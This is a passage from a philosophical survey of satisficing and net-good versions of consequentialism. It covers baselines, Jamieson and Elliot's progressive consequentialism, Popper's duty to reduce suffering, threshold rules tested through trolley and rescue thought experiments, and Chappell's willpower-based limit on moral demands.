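One candidate is the state of the world before the act. If the world stood at 0 before the flood, no option passes, which matches the earlier result. But suppose the agent arrives at the height of the flood, when the world stands at −150 and will recover to −120 if she does nothing. Then every option passes, including E.

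| Measure | A | B | C | D | Do nothing | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total value | −20 | −35 | −60 | −115 | −120 | −130 |
| Change from the flood's height (−150) | +130 | +115 | +90 | +35 | +30 | +20 |
| Difference from doing nothing | +100 | +85 | +60 | +5 | 0 | −10 |

It is hard to believe that E becomes acceptable because the agent arrived later. In either case she makes things 10 units worse than they would have been if she had not intervened. The state before the act is a poor baseline because, measured against it, she gets credit for a recovery she did nothing to bring about and blame for damage she could not prevent.

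Measuring each option against what would happen if the agent did nothing removes this problem. The last row of the table repeats the values from before the flood, so A, B, C and D pass and E fails. In *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, Immerman defends the corresponding baseline for harm to a single person, on which harming someone means making them worse off than they would have been if you had done nothing.

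The outcome if an agent does nothing can differ from the outcome if she does not perform a particular act. The philosopher Jacob Ross imagines an absent-minded grandfather, Ace, whose three-year-old granddaughter asks for a glass of water. He is about to give her arsenic by mistake, which would kill her. He could instead give her water, or drain cleaner, which would badly and permanently injure her. If he would give her arsenic whenever he did not give her drain cleaner, then giving her drain cleaner has the better outcome and passes a test that compares it with not doing so. But it does more harm than good compared with giving her nothing to drink.

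Gustafsson accepts comparing the act with not performing it, but replies that Ace must still give her water to avoid all wrongdoing, because failing to do so is wrong in itself. An optimiser who judges every act and omission can give this reply, but someone who applies the net-good standard to one act at a time cannot, and so has a good reason to choose inaction as the baseline.

Norcross doubts that any baseline is adequate. *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory* discusses his argument against the view that an act is good exactly when the world would have been worse without it. It is hard to say what would have happened instead. In the running example, C is 60 units better than doing nothing and 40 units worse than A, so whether C counts as good depends on which of these would have happened. In *Good and bad actions*, Norcross (1997) concludes that consequentialism cannot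 give a satisfactory account of what makes an action good. The net-good standard is vulnerable to this argument in a way that optimising is not, because an optimiser only has to rank the options against each other.

### Progressive consequentialism

Jamieson and Elliot (2009) developed the fullest modern version of the net-good standard in *Progressive Consequentialism*. As a first approximation, they say that a right action is one whose consequences improve the world. They leave open whether pleasure, the satisfaction of desires or something else makes the world better, and change only how much good an agent must do.

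Jamieson and Elliot recommend the net good standard partly because it is less arbitrary than satisficing. If someone says that 20% of the best available outcome is enough, a critic can ask why not 19.9% or 20.1%. The line between making the world better and failing to do so requires no such number. Jamieson and Elliot also think that optimisers have a strangely static view of morality, since they make the same demand whatever the condition of the world. They would rather see morality as a continuing effort to leave the world better than we found it, with a standard that rises as the world improves. They cite Mill's passage about widening duty as a sign that he thought similarly.

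They recognise that requiring people only to improve the world would let them choose trivial gains. If an agent can produce either N or N + 1 units of benefit with the same effort and certainty, it seems wrong to produce only N. They therefore add an efficiency requirement: an option is acceptable only if no alternative taking the same effort would do more good. In the two-button case, this rules out choosing D if pressing the button for A takes no more effort.

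The requirement does not help when the better option takes slightly more effort. In *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, Slater attacks a similar clause in other theories by describing an agent who can do nothing, spend five units of effort to produce 10 units of good, or spend slightly more effort to produce 10,000. The clause lets her produce only 10 units, because that is the most she can produce with five units of effort. Jamieson and Elliot face the same difficulty, because producing 10 units also improves the world.

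They also need a baseline, and they examine five. They reject using the state of the world at the time of the act, for much the same reason the flood example suggests. If the world is about to become vastly better, the agent need do nothing, and may even do harm as long as she does not cancel the whole gain. If it is about to become catastrophically worse, she must bring it back above its earlier level, however much effort that takes.

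Comparing the act with inaction fits Jamieson and Elliot's guiding idea better. By that standard, a person must add something to a world that is already going well, or make a disaster less bad than it would have been. But they reject this baseline, partly because consequentialists have generally denied that the difference between acting and not acting matters in itself.

Jamieson and Elliot's other reason is a situation in which anything the agent does will make matters worse. Suppose the only options in the running example were inaction and E, which is worse than inaction. They say that the theory would then require the agent to perform E, the least harmful action, when she should obviously do nothing. One could avoid this by accepting any option at least as good as inaction, but doing nothing would then always be acceptable, however much good the agent could do. A better solution is to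 add that she should do nothing when she cannot improve on inaction.

Jamieson and Elliot prefer to use as the baseline the world as it would be at the later time if the agent did not exist then. They keep the effects of her earlier life and ignore the effects of her death or disappearance. If she cannot improve on that world, she should do nothing. But the same instruction would work equally well with inaction as the baseline, so this case gives no reason to prefer theirs.

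The new baseline also creates a difficulty, which Jamieson and Elliot discuss. Suppose the world would be worth N without the agent, and her natural kindness would lead her to bring it to N + 2. If she suppresses her kindness and brings it only to N + 1, she has still improved on the world without her. Jamieson and Elliot reply that suppressing her kindness probably takes at least as much effort as acting on it, in which case the efficiency requirement forbids the lesser result. If it takes less effort, they are willing to say that duty requires only N + 1 and that N + 2 would be supererogatory.

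Jamieson and Elliot also considered including the agent's usual behaviour in the baseline, so that she has to improve on what she would naturally have done. This would make morality extremely demanding for Gandhi, whose good works would already be part of the baseline, while the fraudster Bernard Madoff could act rightly by showing a little common decency. A baseline of what one could reasonably expect of a typical person would treat Gandhi and Madoff alike. But someone would have to decide what is reasonable to expect, and they fear that this would bring back the arbitrary threshold they had criticised in satisficing.

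Their final baseline does not fit well with the idea that morality should demand more as the world improves. An agent who must leave the world better than it would be without her can do so by adding one unit of good, whether the world is miserable or flourishing. She need not contribute more in a flourishing world, even though the total there is higher. The efficiency requirement may require more good from her, but only at the level of effort she has already chosen.

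This leaves it unclear how demanding the theory is. Jamieson and Elliot expect some readers to find it too weak and others to find it too strong. They suggest that any plausible consequentialist theory will be much more demanding than common sense, and that almost everyone fails to meet its demands almost all the time. This is surprising for a theory meant to answer the demandingness objection, and it would require a stronger condition than that an act improve the world.

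### Popper's duty to reduce suffering

Karl Popper lowered the demand in another way, by limiting which goods people have a duty to produce. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), he denied that suffering and happiness are morally symmetrical. He thought that a person in pain makes a direct appeal for help, but that there is no comparable appeal to increase the happiness of someone who is already doing well. He proposed that public policy should aim at the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness. Philosophers call such views negative utilitarianism.

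Bentham regarded preventing pain and producing pleasure as equivalent. Suppose A would give 100 units of extra pleasure to people who are already comfortable, while C would relieve 60 units of pain. Bentham's calculation favours A. On Popper's view, the agent should choose C, and the pleasure in A is at most an optional benefit. Slote mentioned Popper's view as a possible form of satisficing because it permits people to produce less total good than they could.

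A duty to reduce suffering as far as possible is non-optimising only with respect to total good, because it still requires people to choose the option that reduces suffering most. Jamieson and Elliot note that such a duty would be extremely demanding, and with so much suffering in the world, it could require almost as much of a well-off person as ordinary utilitarianism does. To make it less demanding, one would also have to say that less than the greatest possible reduction is enough.

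The best-known objection comes from the philosopher R. N. Smart, who replied to Popper in 1958. Smart imagined a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone now alive will suffer at some point if they go on living, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. If reducing suffering is all that matters, the ruler has a duty to use it.

A less demanding version is still open to the objection. If the ruler only has to reduce suffering by some amount, he is no longer required to kill everyone, since he could build a hospital instead. But he is still permitted to use the weapon, because it also reduces suffering and the happiness it destroys does not count against it. An ordinary net-good standard can forbid the weapon if the happiness people would have had outweighs their suffering.

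Popper could answer that reducing suffering was only part of his ethics. He listed it alongside tolerance and resistance to tyranny, and a ruler who killed everyone without their consent would violate both of those. This is a good defence of Popper, but it relies on principles that do not depend on how much suffering an act prevents. A consequentialist who wants to use his idea as a complete standard still has to count the happiness the weapon would destroy.

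## Thresholds for good enough, and the objection that they permit pointless loss

A satisficer who thinks a threshold of zero is too low has to say where the threshold should be. Hurka (2004), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, develops a distinction he first drew in 1990 between absolute-level satisficing, which requires a fixed amount of value, and comparative satisficing, which requires the agent to come close enough to the best she could do. The threshold of 50 used so far is absolute.

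### Two meanings of "good enough"

Hurka's comparative test requires the agent to make some reasonable percentage of the largest improvement open to her. Suppose the absolute threshold is 50, a comparative satisficer requires two thirds of the largest improvement, and the agent can improve matters by up to 60 units. Her obligation then depends on how good things are when she acts.

| Value now | Best she can reach | Absolute threshold requires at least | Comparative threshold requires at least |
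|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70 | 50 | 50 |
| −100 | −40 | −40 | −60 |
| 60 | 120 | 60 (no improvement) | 100 |

If things stand at 10, the two satisficers agree. If nothing the agent does can bring things up to 50, the absolute satisficer requires her to do all she can, as an optimiser would, while the comparative satisficer lets her stop 20 units short of that. If things are already good enough, the absolute satisficer requires no improvement, but the comparative satisficer still requires an improvement of 40 units.

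Hurka accepts the absolute view for pleasure and contentment. You need not fetch yourself a snack when you feel fine, and he adds that a bystander need not fetch you one either, though she would have to help if you were miserable. He rejects the comparative view because it would let you relieve only a reasonable percentage of someone's intense pain, even if you could relieve all of it without giving anything up. If many people were in pain, it would let you help some and leave the rest in pain.

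Hurka finds even the absolute view implausible for goods such as knowledge and achievement, which some philosophers value whether or not anyone enjoys them. A Bach or an Einstein could reach a modest threshold of achievement with little effort, and would then have no duty to develop his talent further. A threshold high enough to stretch him would be beyond almost everyone else. Hurka also notes that the Olympic motto does not set reasonable speed as the goal. He thinks our intuitions favour maximising achievement and satisficing about pleasure, but he does not think logic requires this combination.

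This makes Hurka's absolute view a weak answer to the demandingness objection. Someone who could help the victims of a famine is usually in the position shown in the second row of the table. The situation is far below any plausible threshold and will stay there whatever she does, so on this view she must do all she can.

### Exact rules

In *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, Bradley (2006) formulated several versions of satisficing precisely enough to test. Each contains a number that the satisficer must supply. The table below applies three of these versions to the six options of the running example, worth 100 (A), 85 (B), 60 (C), 5 (D), 0 (doing nothing) and −10 (E), and then to the same options in the flood, which lowers every value by 120.

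| Rule | An act is right exactly when | Original values | Values lowered by 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed level | it is worth at least 50, or no alternative is better | A, B, C | A |
| Share of the range | it falls short of the best by at most one fifth of the gap between worst and best | A, B | A, B |
| Fixed distance | it falls short of the best by at most 10 | A | A |

Under the range rule, an act may fall short of the best option by up to a fifth of the gap between E and A. That gap is 110 units, so an act may fall short by 22 and must be worth at least 78. After the flood the gap is the same but the best option is worth −20, so an act must be worth at least −42. B passes both times, at 85 before the flood and −35 after it. The fixed-distance rule requires at least 90 before the flood and −30 after it, so B misses by 5 units both times.

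Only the fixed-level satisficer gives a different answer after the flood. No option now reaches 50, so she falls back on the clause about the best option and requires A. Without that clause, she would have to call every option wrong, just as anyone who applies the net-good standard to total value does.

A simpler comparative rule, which requires a percentage of the best option's value, gives the wrong results in some cases. If an act must be worth at least 80% of the best, the agent needs at least 80 units and may choose A or B. After the flood, however, the threshold is 80% of −20, or −16, and even the best option falls short. The rule also becomes too lenient if every value rises by 1,000. A is then worth 1,100, so the agent needs only 880 and may choose E, which is worth 990. Percentages of value make sense only if the scale has a natural zero. The Celsius scale lacks one, which is why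 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10. The range rule avoids the problem because it uses only the differences in value between options.

The range rule has its own fault, because its threshold depends on the worst option. Suppose the agent could also do something catastrophic, F, worth −1,000. The gap between worst and best grows to 1,100 units. An act may now fall short of the best by a fifth of that, or 220 units, so it passes if it is worth at least −120. All six of the original options pass, including E. It is hard to see why being able to cause a catastrophe should make a smaller harm acceptable.

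The fixed-distance rule is unaffected by F, but its margin stays the same however much is at stake. The rule permits an agent who can do 10 units of good or none to do none. If she faces a hundred such choices, she can forgo 1,000 units without ever acting wrongly.

One can also combine the two kinds of threshold, and Hurka reads Slote as lowering the demand in both ways at once. If an act passes by either reaching 50 or coming within a fifth of the range, the agent may choose A, B or C before the flood and A or B after it. This rule permits everything that either part permits, so any complaint that one part is too lax also applies to the combination.

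Two more of Bradley's rules set a threshold for the situation after the act. The first requires the total value of that situation to reach a certain level, which lets an agent do harm whenever the world is going well. If the world's value is 1,000 and the level is 900, she may choose E, which lowers the value to 990. The second requires each individual's welfare to reach a certain level. If ten people each have a welfare of 100 and the level is 50, an agent may take half of what each of them has.

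*In Defense of a Version of Satisficing Consequentialism* (Rogers 2010) claims that Bradley's rule about total value comes from a misreading of Hurka. Hurka discussed how far an agent must improve a situation, and Rogers thinks that a rule faithful to Hurka would also forbid the agent from leaving it worse than she found it. Rogers later builds this prohibition into his own theory.

### Replacing a better outcome with a worse one

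Bradley's central objection is that every version of satisficing lets an agent bring about a worse outcome in order to prevent a better one. Suppose an outcome worth 100 will follow if an agent does nothing, but she can act to bring about one worth 20 instead. If 20 is good enough, satisficing permits her to act, even though she has nothing to gain.

A satisficer who sets the threshold at 50 can reply that 20 is not good enough. But then the agent may replace the outcome worth 100 with one worth 50. The fixed-distance rule allows her to replace it with one worth 90, and the range rule allows her to replace it with one worth 80 if her worst option is worth 0.

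No choice of numbers solves the problem, because each of these rules judges an act only by the values of the available outcomes. Whenever a rule permits an option that is not the best, there could be another choice with the same values in which the best outcome will come about by itself and the agent can produce the lesser one only by interfering. The rule must treat both choices alike, so it must permit the interference. A satisficer who avoided this by permitting only the best acts would be an optimiser.

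Bradley calls this the gratuitous prevention of goodness, meaning that the agent prevents it for no reason. Rogers distinguishes this from what he calls inappropriate prevention, in which the agent has a reason for passing over the better outcome, but not a good enough one. Letting a stranger drown to keep one's shoes dry is inappropriate prevention, while letting him drown on a whim is gratuitous. Rogers thinks an acceptable theory must forbid both.

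### Achilles and the warrior

The couch case is very abstract, and Slote might say that his moderate people do nothing so perverse. Mulgan (1994), in *The Demands of Consequentialism*, uses an example closer to Slote's own. Achilles is locked in a room with a keypad and a screen that shows how many people live below the poverty line. If he enters a number, that many people will rise out of poverty and the door will open. Every number takes the same negligible effort to enter. Achilles enters a fairly large number, well short of the total, and says that helping so many people in one day is good enough.

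Mulgan finds this explanation absurd, but he argues that Achilles does much the same as Slote's dying warrior, who asks for his family to be comfortably off when he could ask for more. The warrior seems innocent because we think only of his family, who will have plenty. He could also have asked for help for everyone in poverty, but didn't.

Slote could defend the warrior without defending Achilles by requiring an agent to do enough for each person she could help. The warrior would then have to wish that everyone be fairly well off, and Achilles would have to enter the full number. But in ordinary life there is always someone we could help who is not fairly well off, so this duty would leave us as little time for our own projects as maximising does. If the agent need only do enough good in total, she can stop much sooner, but Achilles could then enter less than the full number.

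Slote defends moderation on the ground that the moderate person does not need more, and Mulgan also looks for a moral counterpart to this reason. Achilles himself does not need more people to escape poverty, but that does not excuse him from helping them, because they need it. He would be excused if nobody needed further help, but a morality that let people stop helping only then would again be extremely demanding.

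A satisficer might accept the verdict on Achilles but say that it matters little, because Achilles does a great deal of good and harms nobody. That defence is not available in Mulgan's next case.

### Mary on the bridge

*How Satisficers Get Away with Murder* (Mulgan 2001) describes a runaway trolley heading for a cliff with ten passengers aboard. Mary is on a bridge over the line with a heavy sandbag, a light sandbag and an innocent bystander called Bob. She must choose whether to save the passengers with a sandbag or by killing Bob. She knows the result of each option, and none requires any sacrifice from her.

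| Mary's act | Result | Deaths | Net lives saved, compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the heavy sandbag | The trolley stops | 0 | 10 |
| Shoot Bob, who falls on the track | The trolley stops, but Bob dies | 1 | 9 |
| Throw the light sandbag | The trolley teeters and two passengers fall out | 2 | 8 |
| Throw Bob | The trolley kills Bob, teeters, and one passenger falls out | 2 | 8 |
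| Do nothing | The trolley goes over the cliff | 10 | 0 |

Almost everyone agrees that Mary must throw the heavy sandbag. Mulgan's argument against the satisficer, as Turri, in *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily*, reconstructs it, runs as follows:

1. It is wrong for Mary to shoot Bob.
2. According to satisficing consequentialism, Mary may throw the light sandbag, because the outcome is good enough.
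3. If one outcome is good enough, so is any other that is at least as good.
4. The outcome of shooting Bob is at least as good as that of throwing the light sandbag.
5. So, according to satisficing consequentialism, Mary may shoot Bob.
6. So satisficing consequentialism is false.

Using the light sandbag looks like the kind of imperfect help that satisficers want to permit. If they permit it, they must also permit shooting Bob, which leaves one more person alive, and throwing Bob, which leaves the same number alive. The argument assumes that killing Bob has no further bad effects, such as frightening other people away from bridges. A satisficer could insist that killings always have such effects, but the critic could outweigh them by putting more passengers on the trolley.

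Optimisers also face objections about killing, as in the case of the surgeon who takes one patient's organs to save five. They can answer that if the killing has the best outcome, our horror may come from experience of ordinary murders, which don't have the best outcome. Slater points out that a satisficer can't give this answer about Bob, because throwing the heavy sandbag was better by the satisficer's own ranking of the outcomes.

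### High lines and low lines

A satisficer can forbid Mary to shoot Bob by raising the threshold. Mulgan argues that this gives up the advantage that made satisficing attractive, because a threshold high enough to rule out atrocities still requires people to make enormous sacrifices.

The fixed-distance rule shows how little room there is between the two. In the earlier example, a man wants to spend $100 on new shoes when the money could save a life. We assume he has no other options and ignore the small pleasure of the shoes. If the permitted distance from the best is less than the value of one life, he must give the money away, and so must anyone else whenever $100 would save someone. If the distance is one life or more, he may buy the shoes, but Mary may also shoot Bob, because that outcome is also one life short of the best.

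If the threshold is a percentage of the possible good, the verdict depends on how many people are involved. Shooting Bob achieves 90% of the possible good, measured from what happens if Mary does nothing. A satisficer who demands 95% can forbid the shooting, but must permit it if the trolley carries twenty people, since the net saving is then nineteen lives out of twenty. A 95% threshold is still harsh, because a woman who could save twenty lives by giving up nearly everything she owns would have to save at least nineteen.

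A fixed level does no better. If it is low enough to permit the light sandbag, it also permits shooting Bob. If it is high, people will often be unable to reach it and will then be required to maximise.

Weber (2025) argues in *When Enough Is Not Enough* that the problem arises because satisficers try to limit how much a person must bear by limiting how much good she must do, although the most valuable outcomes are not always the most burdensome to produce. If the threshold in the running example is 90, the agent must choose A even if she will die as a result and B would be no burden to her. If it is 50, she may choose C even if A is just as easy. The threshold can therefore be too high for one agent and too low for another who faces options with the same values.

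Weber's diagnosis is a convincing criticism of satisficing as an answer to the demandingness objection. It does not apply to someone who, like Tucker's Suzy, defends settling for enough even when getting more would require no sacrifice. But Suzy was choosing how well her own life should go. Anyone who extends her attitude to other people's lives has to defend Achilles's choice, and then Mary's.

### Doing and allowing

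The couch and trolley cases are shocking partly because the agent acts to make the outcome worse. A satisficer might therefore say that people may allow a lesser outcome but may not bring one about. Under this rule, the agent on the couch may let a lesser outcome happen but may not get up to prevent a better one, and Mary may not shoot Bob.

Rogers mentions a related distinction that he credits to the philosopher Earl Conee. Someone who chooses the less enjoyable of two films misses a better evening but does not, in the ordinary sense, prevent one, because nothing already under way would have led to it. In the couch case, by contrast, the agent stops something already under way that would have led to the better outcome. Rogers doubts that the distinction makes any serious difference to the argument, and he continues to use "prevent" for both cases.

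This reply creates a problem for consequentialists. The outcome worth 20 is just as bad whether the agent produces it or lets it happen, so someone who judges acts only by the value of their outcomes cannot treat the two differently. Mulgan lists the distinction between doing and allowing among common non-consequentialist distinctions.

A satisficer who accepts the distinction anyway has trouble meeting Bradley's requirement that satisficers show their view is needed to solve some problem. If morality strictly forbade doing harm but was lenient about allowing it, that alone would answer much of the demandingness objection, because the man who buys the shoes only allows someone to die. A satisficer would then no longer need a threshold to excuse him.

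The distinction does not help with Achilles either. He makes nobody poor and merely allows some people to remain poor. If he acts wrongly, then failing to do good can be as hard to defend as undoing it, at least when doing more would require no sacrifice from the agent.

### Turri's reply

Turri answers Mulgan by denying that the light sandbag is good enough. He proposes that an outcome is not good enough if the agent could have produced a better one without giving up anything of appreciable personal importance. Mary gives up nothing whichever option she chooses, so only the heavy sandbag is good enough. Turri does not think this is too demanding, because asking someone to produce a better outcome is not harsh if she loses nothing by it.

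Turri's condition also deals with Achilles and the agent on the couch, but only by requiring the best option, as optimising does, whenever that option involves no sacrifice. It therefore conflicts with Slote's view of his own examples. The dying warrior could have made the larger wish without sacrificing anything, so under this condition he acted wrongly in asking for less.

Turri anticipates a revised case in which Mary has a weak spine and knows that throwing the heavy sandbag will paralyse her. His condition then no longer rules out every alternative to throwing it. He replies that the condition is only a necessary one, so it does not imply that she may throw the light sandbag. He adds that our intuitions are less clear once the best act demands a serious sacrifice.

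The revised case is more damaging than this reply suggests. Mary can still shoot Bob without any sacrifice of her own, which leaves one person dead. Turri's condition counts an outcome as good enough only if it is at least that good, so it forbids throwing the light sandbag, which leaves two dead, as well as throwing Bob and doing nothing. The only acts it does not forbid are throwing the heavy sandbag and shooting Bob. Unless Mary has a duty to accept paralysis, she may commit murder. If she refuses to do either act, she acts wrongly. An optimiser would at least tell her to throw the heavy sandbag.

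Turri admits that he has not said what is sufficient for an outcome to be good enough. He calls his result inconclusive and thinks satisficers still need to give a fuller account.

### Rogers's version

Rogers tries to supply one and to meet Bradley's conditions at the same time. *Accommodating Options* quotes his principle in full. There is a number n such that an act is right exactly when it maximises utility or meets all of the following conditions:

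- The situation after the act is worth at least n.
- That situation is worth at least as much as the situation before the act.
- Each better alternative either would leave the agent significantly worse off than before, or would not make the situation appreciably better.

Rogers arrived at these conditions by testing simpler ones. A rule that only forbids making things worse fails in the case of Smith, who enjoys eating a cookie but would have had the same pleasure, and other people more, if he had left it alone. Eating it improves the situation but prevents a better outcome for no reason, so the rule must also include a comparison with the alternatives.

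Rogers excuses an agent from choosing a better alternative only if it would require a sacrifice that is significant compared with what is at stake. If any sacrifice were enough, Jack, the agent in his example, could pass over the best act merely because it lowered his own welfare. Rogers gives no formula for what counts as significant and leaves it to judgement.

The words "not appreciably better" are meant to cover cases like Trent's. He is relaxing on a bench and would enjoy a candy bar slightly more than staying there. Fetching it would be no real sacrifice, but Rogers thinks requiring him to get up would be too demanding. Whether a gain is appreciable depends partly on the effort it takes, so a small gain may count if it takes almost none.

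To apply the principle to the running example, let n be 50 and suppose the world stands at 0 before the act. If A requires no sacrifice from the agent, she must choose it. If A would leave her significantly worse off and the other options would not, she may choose A or B, but not C, since B is 25 units better than C and requires no sacrifice. The principle also forbids the agent on the couch from replacing 100 with 20, and Mary from shooting Bob when using the heavy sandbag would require no sacrifice from her.

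The implications of Rogers's principle are less clear when the heavy sandbag would paralyse Mary, because they depend on how one values the situation before she acts. If it counts as a situation with eleven living people, shooting Bob makes it worse, and so does throwing the light sandbag. Mary must then maximise by throwing the heavy sandbag and accepting paralysis. If the value of the situation already reflects the coming disaster, shooting Bob improves it. Mary may then shoot him, provided that the result reaches n, because the only better alternative involves a grave sacrifice. The net-good standard faced the same difficulty about baselines in the flood.

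*Accommodating Options* raises several further objections, including one about people who harm or neglect only themselves. A man who tears a muscle by lifting weights carelessly has made the situation worse when a better alternative was available, so by Rogers's principle he has acted immorally as well as foolishly. By the same principle, it is wrong for someone to holiday alone in Belgium when he would have enjoyed Fiji appreciably more, or to give up his own trip to Fiji to send a friend to Belgium if the friend enjoys it appreciably less than he would have enjoyed Fiji. In an appendix Rogers considers a version that is stricter only about appreciable worsening, but a torn muscle may well be appreciable, and the people in the two holiday cases make nothing worse.

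An optimiser has to accept all these verdicts too. They count more heavily against Rogers because he set out to fit common-sense intuitions about when people may do less than the best.

The same paper objects that Rogers does not explain where n comes from, and that n makes his theory harsh in bad situations. After the flood, no option in the running example reaches 50, so the agent must choose A, even if it costs her life and B would cost her nothing. In such a situation she would have to die to save one other person whose life would be only one unit better than hers.

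Why, then, does Rogers need a threshold at all? Suppose we delete the condition about n and keep the other two. Mary still may not shoot Bob when using the heavy sandbag requires no sacrifice, and the agent on the couch still may not spoil the better outcome. The agent in the running example may still choose B when A demands a significant sacrifice, and she may now also do so after the flood. The condition about n never permits anything that the other conditions forbid. It only makes people maximise when the situation will stay bad whatever they do, as in a famine, which is when the demandingness objection is strongest. Rogers does give a version of satisficing that forbids most pointless loss, but its leniency comes from the clause about sacrifice and the allowance for trivial gains. It therefore does not meet Bradley's other condition, that satisficing be necessary to solve the problem.

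## Limiting what an agent must give up

A simpler approach than Rogers's is to drop the threshold for the value of outcomes and limit the sacrifice directly, so that an agent must do the best she can unless that would require her to sacrifice too much. Anyone who takes this approach has to say how to measure an agent's sacrifice and how much is too much.

### Counting the agent's own welfare

Bradley discussed two rules that keep a fixed level of value but add a condition about self-sacrifice. He based one on Turri's idea of what makes an outcome good enough and the other on a suggestion from the philosopher Garrett Cullity. The choice below shows how such rules can go wrong. Suppose an outcome must be worth at least 50 to be good enough.

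| Option | Agent's welfare | Other people's welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| X | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Y | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Z | 11 | 40 | 51 |

A lenient rule lets the agent choose any option worth at least 50, provided the best option would be worse for her. The best option, W, is worse for her than the others, so she may choose X, Y or Z. But Y is no better for her than X, and it leaves other people 30 units worse off. The rule therefore still permits the gratuitous prevention of goodness.

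A stricter rule lets her choose an option only if every better option, not just the best one, would be worse for her. She may no longer choose Y, because X is better and no worse for her. But she may still choose Z, which takes 40 units from other people to gain one for herself. Slater notes that the rule Bradley took from Cullity likewise rules out gratuitous prevention but permits selfish acts that seem obviously wrong.

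### Chappell's limit on effort

Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, gives up the fixed level of value. He does not think that people may do less good than they could for no reason, and he wants to excuse them only from unreasonable burdens. He calls the general form of his view Constrained Maximizing. On this view, an act is permissible exactly when it produces at least as much utility as every alternative that is either

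- acceptably burdensome, or
- no more burdensome than the act itself.

The first clause sets the least that an agent must do. The second prevents waste by requiring an agent who accepts a heavier burden to do as much good as she can with it.

Chappell then measures burdens by willpower, the mental effort of getting oneself to act. In Willpower-Satisficing Consequentialism, X is the most willpower that morality can demand of an agent in her situation. An act is permissible exactly when no alternative she could perform within a certain willpower limit would produce more utility. That limit is either X or the willpower that the act itself takes, whichever is greater.

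Suppose X is 3, and the six options of the running example take the following amounts of willpower.

| Option | A | B | C | D | Do nothing | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 100 | 85 | 60 | 5 | 0 | −10 |
| Willpower | 9 | 6 | 7 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Permissible? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |

D is the best the agent can do with up to 3 units of willpower, so it is the least she must do. A and B go beyond duty. C does far more good than D, but it is wrong because B does more good than C with less effort. No fixed level of value could produce this pattern, because any level low enough to permit D would also permit C.

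Chappell's account of supererogation also improves on the older one. If an agent could do enormous good by staying in her chair, a satisficer with a fixed level would have to say that she exceeds her duty by staying. On Chappell's view she is required to stay, because doing so takes no effort.

One of Chappell's reasons for measuring effort instead of loss of welfare comes from comparing two cases. In the first, a man who has never thought of giving away much money could save many lives by donating part of his savings. In the second, he sets up the same donation while sleepwalking, gets used to the idea in a dream, and wakes to find that he only has to leave the payment alone. He loses the same amount of money either way, but Chappell thinks morality is less demanding in the second case.

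People can also feel burdened by demands that would benefit them. A lazy person may need a lot of willpower to get to the gym even if he knows he will feel better as soon as he starts. The relevant effort is getting himself there, not the physical effort of lifting the weights.

Chappell's remaining reason concerns a puzzle raised by the philosopher David Sobel. If demandingness depends on how much people lose, it is hard to see why people complain about the demands on the rich. The poor lose far more when the rich keep their money than the rich would lose by giving it away. Chappell answers that although the poor suffer more, nobody is telling them to do anything difficult.

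A limit that measures only effort can require an agent to accept a great loss when doing so is easy, as Chappell's example of Adam shows. Adam has taken a pill that temporarily suppresses his emotions, and he must choose between saving his best friend and saving five strangers. Letting his friend die would be easy for him now, but he knows he will be devastated for the rest of his life once the pill wears off. Chappell accepts that Adam must save the strangers, and suspects that readers who disagree do not really think saving the five is the better outcome.

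For readers who do think so and still want to excuse Adam, Chappell mentions a mixed measure that counts both willpower and welfare, though he does not favour it. It would require an exchange rate between the two, but it fits the original complaint better. Those who objected to Singer's conclusion were worried about living almost as poorly as a refugee, which would be a great loss even for someone who found it easy to choose.

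### Using blame to set the limit

A single limit on willpower for everyone would favour selfish people, because they need more willpower to do the same amount of good. Chappell therefore lets the limit, X, vary between agents and over time. He draws on a separate theory of blame, which holds that people deserve blame when they act with too little concern for others. X is the amount of willpower an agent must be ready to spend at a given time to show adequate concern.

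If a selfish man needs 20 units of willpower to treat others decently, his limit is at least 20. If he later becomes kinder and needs only 5 units to behave equally well, his limit falls to a quarter of what it was. For the same reason, a person who longs to spoil other people's happiness can't excuse himself by saying the desire is hard to resist. Nobody with adequate concern for others would give in to it, so his limit rises to cover the effort of resisting.

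This makes the limit less arbitrary than a threshold of 50 units. Chappell argues that there is a natural boundary between blaming someone slightly and not blaming him at all, but no such boundary among outcomes that are merely better or worse. An objection is that we blame people because they have acted wrongly, so blame cannot also explain wrongness. Chappell replies that blame comes first and that we understand it better than the idea of an impermissible act. This avoids the circularity, but we then need a theory of blame to determine how much concern is adequate, which is much the same question as how much morality may require.

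Chappell considers another objection the most serious. Suppose someone may spend the evening on the sofa but decides to train for a marathon. She could almost certainly do more good with the willpower that training takes. By Chappell's second clause, she therefore acts wrongly in training, although it would have been permissible to stay on the sofa. Chappell suggests that it might take far more willpower to follow a lifelong policy of never making an effort for anything except moral ends. He calls this reply promising but not decisive. But his criterion judges single acts, and helping a charity this evening might be no harder than going for a run.

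### All or nothing

In 2017 the philosopher Joe Horton described a case that shows why the second clause is attractive. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, lose both arms saving one child, or lose both arms saving both. Most people think you may refuse to make such a sacrifice and may also choose to save both children. But it seems wrong to save only one, since you could save the other without any further sacrifice.

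Chappell's view gives all these verdicts if saving the children would take more willpower than the limit. Gordon-Solmon (2020) explains the verdicts by pointing out that your arms are the only thing at stake that you are specially permitted to protect. Once you have given them up, you have nothing left to protect by leaving the second child behind.

The verdicts nevertheless lead to a puzzle, which Pummer (2019) sets out in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*. Suppose you dislike one of the children and are willing to save only the other.

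1. It is permissible to save neither child.
2. It is wrong to save only one.
3. So you ought to save neither child rather than save only one.

Horton finds this conclusion unacceptable, because a good moral theory would not discourage you from saving the one child. He solves the problem by denying the first premise in your case. If you are willing to lose your arms for one child, you can no longer cite the loss of your arms as a reason for not saving both. You must therefore save both, and if you won't, you should at least save one.

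Pummer finds two difficulties with Horton's view. First, it implies that nobody who makes a sacrifice to help others does more than her duty, since anyone who makes the sacrifice was willing to make it. Second, it implies that someone who is willing to lose her arms but in the end decides to keep them acts wrongly, while someone who was never willing to help does nothing wrong.

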